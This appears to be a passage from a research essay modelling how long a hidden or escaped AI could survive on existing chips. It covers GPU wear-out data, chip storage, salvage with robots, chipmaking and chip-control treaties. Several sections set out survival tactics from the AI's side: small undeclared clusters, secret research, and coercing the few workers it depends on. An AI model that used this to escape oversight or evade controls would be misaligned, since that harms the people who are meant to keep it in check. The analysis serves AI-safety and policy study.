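Early failures are common in new data centres. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of Spanish language models, notes that a brand-new cluster is more likely to contain faulty GPUs. After Meta introduced AMD chips, their training-failure rate fell to less than half its peak as the company solved new problems (*Architecting for Hardware Diversity*, 2026). Heavy use can also expose defects that factory tests would probably miss, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). An AI that took over established data centres would avoid much of this early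 trouble, because the operators would already have replaced many of the weak chips.

The clearest record of wear-out comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 19,319 of its GPUs, of which 4,220 failed, many at around 3.5 years. The Weibull shape was about 5 for GPUs that lost contact with their server and about 7 for the main group of memory failures, so both failure rates rose steeply with age. However, very few of the GPUs installed in 2016 or later failed. Both kinds of failure were typical signs of a failing resistor on the circuit board, so one cheap part can determine when a whole generation of expensive chips wears out.

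Titan's record has also led to some pessimistic forecasts. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that the world loses computing capacity at a rate of 0.3 a year, because Titan's GPUs lasted an average of 2.8 years before failing. At that constant rate, only 17% of capacity would remain after six years. But that average covers only GPUs that failed, and 78% of the GPUs in Min's data had not failed when their records ended. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, points to survival curves for the machine's best-cooled section. More than 95% of the GPUs there lasted three years. At six years, over 90% were still working in the best positions and over 60% in the worst.

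Current chips haven't been in use long enough to show when they will wear out. With a scale of ten years and a shape of 4, fewer than 1% would fail from wear in their first three years, so a low failure rate today doesn't rule out mass failure a decade from now. Goedecke cites company statements about older chips. Google has described running its own AI chips at full utilization after eight years, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server, a type on sale since 2020. These statements aren't survival statistics, so they make a lifetime of around ten years plausible but don't establish it.

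### The dispute over six-year lifetimes

Chip lifetimes in company accounts are the years over which a company expects to use a chip and spreads its cost. A $30,000 chip costs $5,000 a year over six years but $10,000 a year over three, so a longer schedule raises reported profit. Amazon lengthened its schedule for servers from three years to four in January 2020, according to SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025), which argues that GPUs stay useful for longer than many people claim. AFP reports that before the current AI boom, big cloud companies typically used a schedule of about six years.

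The investor Michael Burry has called stretching these schedules "one of the most common frauds in the modern era", Fortune (2025) reports. Burry and Mihir Kshirsagar, of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), think two or three years is realistic. Nvidia defends four to six years, citing actual use.

One much-repeated claim is that GPUs physically fail after one to two years of normal AI workloads, or three at most. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* attributes it to an unnamed Google architect, and Shilov, a writer for the technology site Tom's Hardware, also reported it. Goedecke traced it to an anonymous investor's social media post, which quoted what was apparently an interview from a service that pays insiders for their opinions. The claim is weak evidence compared with the survival records from Titan.

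The case for rapid obsolescence is stronger. In a data centre with limited power, a newer chip could produce several times as much output from the electricity an old one uses. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) points out that an H100 becomes almost worthless once its electricity and cooling cost more than its output earns, even if it works perfectly. Cao and colleagues found that the price of a V100 had fallen 99.4%, from $10,000 at launch to $60. Yet groups of 16 V100s could still serve a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

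An AI that can't buy new chips has no reason to discard old ones just because better ones exist elsewhere, but it still has to power them. Cao and colleagues estimate that, with average grid electricity, their V100s caused over 40 times the carbon emissions per token of current chips when running the 70-billion-parameter model, largely because the V100s used far more energy. If electricity rather than hardware is scarce, an AI might have to switch off old chips that still work.

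### Failures in the rest of the data centre

A GPU is useless without power, cooling, storage and a network. The other seven hardware failures in the second-hand cluster were in five ordinary processors and two network cards. Cui and colleagues counted eight system-wide outages over 855 days, none caused by GPU errors. File systems, networks and maintenance caused seven, and a tornado that disturbed the power supply caused the other.

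Network parts seem fairly durable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* gives monthly failure rates at Alibaba of 0.057% for links and 0.051% for switches, both less than 1% a year. On Meta's 32,000-GPU job, switches and cables caused 5.3% of interruptions, solid-state drives 4.4% and cooling 0.3%. A firmware bug left some drives unable to write data, so software faults can disable hardware too.

These figures all come from sites where people do the maintenance. Cooling causes few interruptions partly because staff look after the pumps and fans. Without staff to fix it, one broken pump could shut down hundreds of chips. Power supplies also contain parts that wear out, such as capacitors and fans. Replacements are much easier to make than AI chips, but an AI would still need people or robots to install them.

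Failures may also leave surviving chips in groups that are no longer complete. Some training setups divide each layer of a model among 64 GPUs, and *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) calculates that the failure of just 0.1% of GPUs would then reduce usable capacity to 94%. Smaller groups lose less capacity at first, but the losses grow as more GPUs fail. If 10% of GPUs had failed at random, only 43% of eight-GPU servers would still be complete. An AI could recover most of this capacity by adapting its software to incomplete servers or by moving parts between machines, which would again require physical labor.

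### The stock of chips and the agents it could run

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the world's AI chips have the combined computing capacity of more than 15 million H100s. They would draw over 10 gigawatts, not counting the rest of the servers and data centres. The estimate dates from January 2026, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. The actual number of chips is lower because newer chips each count as more than one H100. At the end of 2025, Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips numbered about 3.4 million and supplied roughly 40% of the total computing capacity (Epoch AI).

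Most of this hardware is new. Epoch AI estimates that the global stock tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the capacity at the end of that year was less than a year old. If the supply of new chips stopped during such rapid growth, the AI would have several years before much of its hardware wore out, but most of the chips would then wear out at around the same time.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many AI agents the hardware could run, counting each continuously running session of a model as one agent. It starts from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027, calculates how many GB300-equivalent chips that memory could supply, and multiplies by the number of agents per chip. The result is tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models. Running day and night, they would work as many hours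 as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. That implies roughly 33 to 167 million agents, since each would run 168 hours a week and a full-time employee works 40.

The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model that needs less computing power per agent. These figures are forecasts of capacity. Many of the chips do not exist yet, and delays in building data centres could postpone their use. Switching to DeepSeek V4 Pro would multiply the number of agents by 11 to 57, but the new agents would be less capable, so this is not purely an efficiency gain.

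### How long the population could hold

The number of running copies is the number of working chips times the number of copies per chip. Suppose that better software can eventually multiply the copies per chip by at most G, without making each copy less capable. If the gains arrive before the losses, the population stays at or above its starting level until S(t) falls to 1/G. For Weibull lifetimes, this happens at:

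$$t^* = \eta\,(\ln G)^{1/k}$$

G = 100 is used here as an illustration, since the compression experiments and theoretical estimates give no firm value. A model that already runs at four bits would need large advances beyond compression to reach it. If chips fail randomly at a constant rate of 0.1 a year, which removes about 10% of the remaining chips annually, the population holds for 46 years. If they wear out instead, with a scale of ten years and a shape of 4, it holds for only about 15 years, although the average chip lifetime is similar (ten years with random failures and nine with wear-out).

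The table shows how many years the population would hold for other gains and lifetimes. All the wear-out columns use a shape of 4.

| Largest software gain, G | Random loss, 0.1 a year | Wear-out, 5-year scale | Wear-out, 10-year scale | Wear-out, 20-year scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 4.6 | 9.1 | 18 |
| 10 | 23 | 6.2 | 12.3 | 25 |
| 100 | 46 | 7.3 | 14.6 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 69 | 8.1 | 16.2 | 32 |
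| 10,000 | 92 | 8.7 | 17.4 | 35 |

Each tenfold software gain adds 23 years under random loss. Under wear-out with a ten-year scale, going from G = 100 to G = 1,000 adds about a year and a half, while doubling chip lifetime adds almost 15 years. With a six-year scale, close to Heninger's figure, the population holds for about nine years at G = 100. If the pessimists were right about physical life and the scale were three years, it would hold for little more than four years.

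The pace of software progress matters little in this case. To reach G = 100 before the chips wear out, the AI needs efficiency gains of about 37% a year. If its efficiency instead triples each year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues inferred from market prices, it reaches that ceiling in about four years. It can then run many more copies for a while, but their number still falls below the starting level after about 15 years.

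The number of agents falls very fast at the end. Suppose the AI starts with 20 million chips and 100 million agents, both round numbers, and has reached G = 100 by the twelfth year. It then has about 1.3 billion agents, even though seven-eighths of its chips have failed. After 16 years it has 14 million agents, and after 18 years about 280,000 on some 550 chips. After 20 years, only about two chips would still work, too few to hold a model the size of Kimi-K2.5, and software could not improve fast enough to change that.

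An AI that needs fewer copies gains only a little time. If a thousandth of the original population is enough, the effect is the same as multiplying G by 1,000, which extends the 15 years to about 18. The AI could keep one copy of a model that needs eight chips running for between 19 and 20 years, if it could bring the last working chips together.

Real chips would fail both at random and from wear. Adding a random loss of 0.1 a year to the ten-year wear-out case shortens the period at G = 100 from 14.6 years to 13.4. The assumption that all chips have the same expected lifetime matters much more. If one chip in ten has a scale of 20 years instead of ten, the population holds for about 25 years, because the chips left at the end are the sturdier ones.

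Titan's record suggests that such differences can be large. Min and colleagues fitted a model in which about 60% of GPUs belong to a group whose memory failures cluster at a similar age. The others last much longer, though the estimates of how much longer are very imprecise. So even if the average failure rate rises steeply with age, a minority of chips could last much longer, and these would be crucial to an AI trying to survive on a small fraction of its chips.

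### Cooling, light use and stored spares

An AI could also slow the ageing of its chips. On Titan, GPUs in the lower, cooler sections of each cabinet lasted longer, and cabinets in the open part of the room did better than those near a wall. Workload may also matter. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, compared two Meta clusters of A100s over 11 months. One had 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days and the other 2.34, and Meta replaced GPUs about three times as often on the first. The researchers suggest that heavier workloads may explain the difference, but other causes are possible. The failure rate also varied widely over time, partly because of a driver bug and new health checks that revealed old problems.

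Another option is to lower clock speeds, as *When GPUs Fail Quietly* (2026) suggests for servers that fail repeatedly. One such server lost contact with its GPUs three times in ten months. Slower chips do less work per hour, but memory bandwidth often limits text generation, so slowing the arithmetic units may reduce output only slightly. If gentler treatment doubled the scale, it would double every period in the wear-out columns of the table. It would help less against random failures and would not prevent damage from a tornado.

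Storing chips unpowered could change the result far more. The calculation so far assumes that every chip runs, and so ages, from the beginning. Once software has raised the number of copies per chip 100-fold, the AI could run its original population on 1% of the chips and switch off the rest. If stored chips did not age and each ran for nine years once switched back on, the stock would last about 900 years. Even a fourfold gain would stretch it to 36 years, longer than a 10,000-fold gain allows when all the chips run together. With storage, the pace of software progress matters again, because chips wear while the AI is still working on the improvements.

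Nine centuries is certainly too optimistic. Switching a chip off removes most of the heat and current that wear it out, but moisture can still corrode its contacts, and some electronic parts age even when unused. The fleet studies cover chips in use, so the rate of loss in storage is a guess. If stored chips aged a tenth as fast as running ones, the limit would be a century or somewhat more. The cooling plant, transformers and buildings would also need repairs long before then.

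To get most of this benefit, an AI would have to start while its chips were still new and give up the extra copies that better software would let it run. That would be easier for an AI that only wanted to keep its position than for one competing with people who were still building chips.

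## How much human leverage would remain if an AI needed few chips

An AI with a large store of spare chips could go for years without human chipmakers. It would still need electricity, repairs and eventually new hardware. Heninger thinks these needs would give an AI a reason to keep people alive. Steven Byrnes, who expects future AIs to need perhaps one chip per human equivalent, thinks a few robots might be enough to meet those needs.

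### One chip, a solar panel and two robots

Byrnes argued this in 2025 in the comments on his essay *Foom & Doom 1*. An anonymous commenter granted for the sake of argument that a superintelligent AI might need very little compute, but objected that it would still need logistics. Chips, robots and solar panels depend on industrial civilisation, and the commenter expected them to stop working within weeks or months without it. The commenter guessed that if an AI wrecked the economy before automating it, the AI would be unable to keep producing robots for at least 300 to 3,000 years.

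Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which every human dies at once, leaving an AI that runs on one chip and is as capable as John von Neumann. It has a solar panel and two robots that it controls remotely. Each chip and panel the robots salvage can run another copy of the AI. The robots also build more robots from salvaged parts and repair one another. Solar panels last about 30 years, and Byrnes has read that GPUs can last for decades, so he asks what would break within weeks or months. He grants that the copies would need a long time to learn to run a chip industry, but thinks they would have enough time.

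The commenter answered that power stations would fail and leave the AI without electricity within two weeks. Byrnes replied that he had included the solar panel for this reason. Many home solar systems shut down when the grid does, but he thinks a resourceful engineer could get around that with car batteries and other common parts. The commenter had not realised that the AI was independent of the grid, and conceded that it could then rebuild supply chains, though painfully and slowly.

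The concession covers an AI that already fits on about one chip, which today's leading models do not. A typical rooftop panel can produce about 400 watts in full sun but averages perhaps 70 over day and night, so an H100 drawing its full 700 watts needs about ten panels, plus batteries. The eight H100s that can hold Kimi-K2.5 need about 80 panels, roughly enough to cover a large barn's roof. A few capable robots could probably install and maintain that many. A million chips would need about ten million panels, along with cables, cooling and constant upkeep. Losing the grid therefore threatens the size of an AI population much more than its survival.

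Salvage would also yield less than Byrnes suggests. He expects the AI to find hundreds of millions of GPUs in big data centres, but Epoch AI estimates that all the world's AI chips in January 2026 were equivalent to about 15 million H100s. Most of the rest would have to be graphics cards from people's homes, which would suit the compact, brain-like AI that Byrnes has in mind but not a model with a trillion parameters.

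The robots are the weakest part of the story. Byrnes notes that students have built remote-controlled robots for about $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal. But people built and repaired those robots, and cooking is much easier than making a gearbox from car parts. In a related discussion, another commenter suspected that each generation of salvaged robots would be less precise than the last, and that the work would wear out the originals.

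For the population to grow, each robot must build more than one working successor before it wears out. If building one takes three months of a robot's labour, the population can grow if robots last a year but will die out if they last a month. Nobody has measured the build time or lifespan of robots working without people. Even if the population doubled every year, it would take 19 years to grow from two robots to a million. That is about as long as an AI could keep a single copy of Kimi-K2.5 running if all its chips ran from the start and wore out on the ten-year scale.

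An AI that could choose when to act wouldn't start with two robots. With ten thousand, it could survive many accidents that would destroy a pair, but it would have to wait for people to build them.

### A simpler way to make chips

Byrnes doesn't expect the AI to copy the present chip industry, which he thinks companies have designed for low cost more than simplicity. His example of an alternative is electron-beam lithography, which draws a circuit onto silicon with a beam of electrons. ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines instead project the whole pattern with light. He believes electron-beam machines are far easier to build, and imagines warehouses holding millions of them to make up for their low speed.

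Engineers have used electron beams in lithography since the 1970s, and *Multi e-beam direct write* (de Boer, 2023) confirms that speed, not resolution, was always the difficulty. Semiconductor Engineering's *Tennant's Law Part 2* explains why fine detail takes so long to write. The time needed to write one spot is inversely proportional to its volume, so halving its width, length and depth makes it take eight times as long. Four times as many spots then fit on the wafer, the silicon disc that holds the chips, so writing the whole wafer takes 32 times as long.

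Writing with many beams at once recovers some of the speed. *Electron beam throughput from raster to imaging* (Zywno, 2016) describes an experimental machine that wrote about one wafer an hour. The American company Multibeam has since launched a machine with an array of miniature columns that each write with one beam (LaPedus, *Multibeam Debuts Next-Gen E-Beam Lithography Tool*).

A rough calculation suggests that Byrnes's warehouses could be smaller than he imagines. If an advanced chip has 70 patterned layers, a machine writes one layer an hour, and each wafer yields 30 working H100-sized chips, one machine makes about 3,750 chips a year. Replacing a tenth of a 20-million-chip stock each year would take about 530 machines. If the features had to be three times finer than the machine could write at that speed, the number would rise 243-fold to about 130,000. An AI that needed only 1,000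 chips could make them within a year with one machine in the first case, or about 65 in the second.

Better software could therefore reduce both the number of chips the AI needs to keep running and the size of the industry needed to replace them. The AI could also use cruder chips. With features ten times as coarse, a machine patterns a wafer 100,000 times as fast and writes a thousand times as many transistors an hour. These chips would use much more electricity for each calculation, so the AI would need more solar panels.

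But lithography is only one part of chipmaking. Even to make a few chips, the AI would need at least one working machine for every other step, as well as very pure materials and a way to make memory. A wafer can take months to pass through thousands of steps, and a mistake near the beginning may not show up until the end. The AI could not shorten that wait by thinking faster. Nobody has tried to build a chip industry this way, so nobody knows whether the salvaged chips would last long enough for the AI to finish.

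### Ten years or fifty

In their debate, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee give median dates for self-sufficient AI that are 40 years apart. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not arrive within 10 years, and in her essay she considers it possible within five. Lee's median is 50 years. He puts the chance of it arriving within 20 years below 10%, and the chance of it never arriving at 10 or 20%.

Both forecasts assume that people go on automating mines, power stations and factories. They estimate how long an AI would have to wait before it could do without people, not how long a lone AI would need to rebuild after a collapse. An AI that waits has no chip shortage, because people keep making chips for it. It faces a shortage only if the supply stops before it can do without people, perhaps because a takeover attempt goes wrong or because people refuse to sell.

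If that gap were ten years, a software gain of less than threefold would keep the original population running in the ten-year wear-out case. If it were fifty years and every chip ran from the start, no plausible gain would be enough. But an AI that ran its chips in turn, for nine years each, and kept the rest in storage would need only about a sixfold gain if stored chips did not age, or about eightfold if they aged a tenth as fast as running ones. It would also have to keep its buildings, power and robots working for the full fifty years.

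Lee bases his scepticism largely on robots he has reported on. Six years before the debate, he visited Starship, a company whose wheeled robots deliver lunch at walking pace, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but they still aren't. He suspects that repairs and thin profit margins held them back. Humanoid robots have a harder job, because human hands combine precise movement with a sensitive touch. These robots also wear out much sooner than people do, and Lee doubts that a robot that had to return to the factory every week would be worth using.

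Cotra thinks weak AI limits today's humanoid robots more than weak hardware does. Companies may already be making about 10,000 a year, and better AI could make them useful. Lee answers that it would take another 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots.

This disagreement comes partly from different views of how many robots an AI needs. If production started at 10,000 a year and doubled annually, the total would pass 5 million after nine years and 100 million after a little over 13. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, and this growth would supply them within her decade. Short lifetimes would do little harm while output kept doubling, because about half of all the robots ever made would be less than a year old. Once growth stopped, though, an AI whose robots lasted only a year would have to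 replace all of them every year.

They also disagree about whether companies will automate the unwritten skills of chip engineers. Lee expects that factories have already automated most routine work and keep people mainly to fix machines, so replacing those people might save only their salaries. Cotra replies that AI companies want more chips than TSMC can make, so anyone who could open new factories without scarce experts would profit enormously. Lee accepts this but suspects that the expertise is hard to transfer to anyone, human or machine.

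In her essay, Cotra adds that the AI industry adopts new technology quickly and faces little regulation, so she expects it to be using capable AI widely within a couple of years at most. This is a fair answer to Lee's examples, since delivery robots and driverless taxis have to operate profitably on public streets. It doesn't do much to answer his point about repairs, which would be an even bigger problem for an AI alone with salvaged robots. Neither forecast comes from a model or a dataset, so the 40-year difference mainly shows how little anyone knows about the timing.

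Cotra also thinks it possible that an AI wouldn't need humanoid robots. A superintelligent AI might direct people and robots in laboratory research to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee agrees that a smart enough AI would probably find a way, but thinks it could take decades.

### The people an AI would still need

Replacement leverage could shrink long before it disappears. Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people, and she would like researchers to map these people's jobs and track their number. If that number fell to thousands or hundreds, an AI would need to coerce or win over only a small group.

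Lee doubts that it will fall that far soon. He expects machines to take over 95 to 99% of many jobs and leave people the rest, such as carrying parts to a robot bolted to the floor. Those people would have to be in many places. If an AI needed a material from a mine in Chile, someone would have to be there to do whatever the robots couldn't. Lee also thinks an AI might technically be able to run a whole society through people with cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace them, though he hopes people wouldn't stand for it.

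Having many workers does not guarantee much leverage, because they would have to refuse together. An AI with several suppliers for a part could play them off against each other. Workers at a sole supplier, such as ASML for lithography machines, could block production by themselves, but they would also be the first people an AI would try to control.

How long people can hold out also matters. An ordinary company that loses its chip supply may be in trouble within months. An AI that needs few chips and has many in storage could wait for years while the strikers ran out of money, changed their minds or died. Efficient software can take away much of the workers' bargaining power, even though the AI will still need them eventually.

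### When both sides have the same software

Whether an AI can get by on few chips is a separate matter from whether it can beat opponents who have many. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of better software and cheaper chips, using this relationship:

$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

Here i is the money a developer spends on training compute, f_h converts it into operations, and f_a converts those operations into the model's performance, p. When f_a or f_h improves, a small developer can reach a level of performance that only the largest could afford before. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The largest developers can also reach a higher level with the same money, which is the performance effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017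 and $5 in 2021, but by then the leading companies were building far more capable systems.

An AI with few chips is like one of the small developers. Suppose it has C_A chips, people have C_H, and the same software multiplies the number of copies per chip by g on both sides:

$$\frac{\text{AI's copies}}{\text{people's copies}} = \frac{C_A \times g}{C_H \times g} = \frac{C_A}{C_H}$$

Software gains that both sides have would not change their relative computing power. The world's stock of chips has recently grown 3.3-fold a year. If people's stock grew at that rate while an AI that started with an equal stock lost 10% of its chips a year, people would have about 49 times as many chips after three years. The AI would then need software about 49 times as efficient as theirs to match them. It might be the better researcher and keep its discoveries secret, but it would have far fewer chips for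 experiments.

This reasoning assumes that people still have their chips and factories. If an AI had already seized most of them, it would have the advantage instead. The reasoning also assumes that people have AIs they can trust. If the hidden AI is a copy of the model running in their own data centres, more chips might just mean more copies of the opponent. Pilz and colleagues similarly note that models that are difficult to control would also be difficult to use for defence.

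Pilz and colleagues expect owners of large clusters to keep an advantage even if AI performance reaches a ceiling, because they can run more copies and run them faster. But the side with more chips does not always win, because some technologies favour the attacker. Even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker one. An AI with few chips could therefore be extremely dangerous to people even if it could not rule them.

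An AI would need many more copies to run an industry than to keep itself running. The earlier round figures of 20 million chips and 100 million agents work out to five agents per chip, so a thousand chips would run 5,000 agents, or 500,000 after a hundredfold software gain. Working day and night, 500,000 agents would work as many hours as about two million full-time employees. Cotra guesses that the AI industry now depends on at least ten times that many people. The agents might work far faster than people, but they would still need robots for the physical jobs.

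### Chip limits and a ban on efficiency research

The commenter who argued with Byrnes also claimed that people would lose all control before superintelligent AI became efficient enough to run on personal computers. The commenter thought that by then the AI would either be benevolent or have killed nearly everyone, so how efficient AI could eventually become mattered little to the immediate danger.

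That order of events is plausible for language models. New abilities tend to appear first on the largest clusters, and Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models running on a gaming card matched them 6 to 12 months later. It is less plausible for the new kind of AI that Byrnes expects, which might need little hardware from the start. Even if the commenter is right about the order, a dangerous AI could exist for a time while still needing hardware that people can find, and chip controls could extend that time.

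The most detailed plan for such controls comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned of extinction from superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and about two years to reach the upper one.

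Several of the rules would affect an AI trying to run on old hardware. Inspectors would track every new AI chip from the factory to a declared site. The coalition could cap yearly production at a level that replaces ageing chips and allows modest growth. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, and nobody could salvage or resell its parts without permission. These rules would make it much harder for an AI to collect hardware in secret, but only while the coalition could still enforce them.

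Better software would weaken the limit of 16 chips. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. To block the same capabilities, the limit would have to drop to about five chips after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Patel and Han found a rate of just under a doubling a year, at which one chip could do the work of 16 after a little over four years. Anson Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, which would shorten that to about 14 months. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that governments could or should monitor them.

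They therefore want to restrict research as well as hardware. The draft covers methods that would greatly reduce the compute needed to train general-purpose AI, methods for training it across scattered sites, and better AI chips and chipmaking. Without the restrictions on software research, the gradual loss of chips would do little to weaken a hidden AI. If it lost 10% of its chips a year while its software became three times as efficient, its effective capacity would still multiply by 2.7 each year. If a ban held software progress to 10% a year, its capacity would shrink by about 1% a year.

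Such a ban would be difficult to enforce against an AI. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing researchers, checking where they work, protecting whistleblowers and placing auditors inside some organisations. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough to keep track of. But these methods are suited to human researchers. Employment checks wouldn't apply to an AI doing its own research, and it would have no reason to answer interview questions honestly. It might also not need a visible cluster. The NanoGPT contest uses eight H100s for a training run, and each attempt in Jaffe and Sherburn's experiments used one H100.

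Most of the draft's limits also apply to training, while an AI in hiding mainly needs inference. The limit of 16 H100s includes a cap of 1,280 gigabytes on the chips' memory. Kimi-K2.5's weights take up about 595 gigabytes, so two full copies would fit in a cluster that nobody has to declare. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if developers have already trained an AI that could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control inference too, with more invasive measures.

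In August 2025, they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to contribute much to superintelligence through inference alone. That is harder to believe now, given METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up research at Anthropic. The draft is better suited to a world that stops before anyone builds a dangerous AI than to one where such an AI is already hiding.

### How much time controls could buy

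The best case for chip controls is that they would work well at the beginning. If the most dangerous abilities appear first in the largest training runs, governments need to watch only a few companies and sites. Pilz and colleagues expect this to address the most severe risks "at least for a time". People could use that time to test new models and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

Controls could also confine an AI that had already escaped. Sixteen H100s would run about 80 agents at the earlier rate of five per chip, which might be enough for a serious cyberattack but not for running an economy. To do more, the AI would have to link many small sites, take over a monitored one or slowly train a better successor. Each would give people another chance to notice it.

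Small clusters are hard to find. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could easily locate data centres with 100,000 H100s, and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. An AI that needs eight chips could run on a cluster far smaller than that. Governments also can't recall models whose weights are already public. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and many of these are free to download.

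Controls could also fail suddenly. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer cut training compute 7.2-fold, equivalent to about two years of normal progress. Another invention of that size would let about two chips do the work of sixteen, with little warning. A brain-like AI of the kind Byrnes expects might fit under the limit from the start. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a careful pause by the leading companies would get harder to maintain, because the access effect would keep increasing the number of groups able to break it.

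With software improving threefold a year, hardware limits alone would probably delay the danger by a few years at most. An effective research ban could delay it much longer, but there is little reason to expect a ban to stop an AI from doing research in secret. Scher and colleagues also considered a stricter plan, in which governments would dismantle the existing chips and the factories that make them. A country that wanted to build superintelligence would then need perhaps a decade or more to rebuild the industry, which would give others time to stop it. They rejected the plan because they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI and think inspectors could monitor the chips well enough. Dismantling the chips would also leave far less hardware for a misaligned AI to seize, store or salvage.
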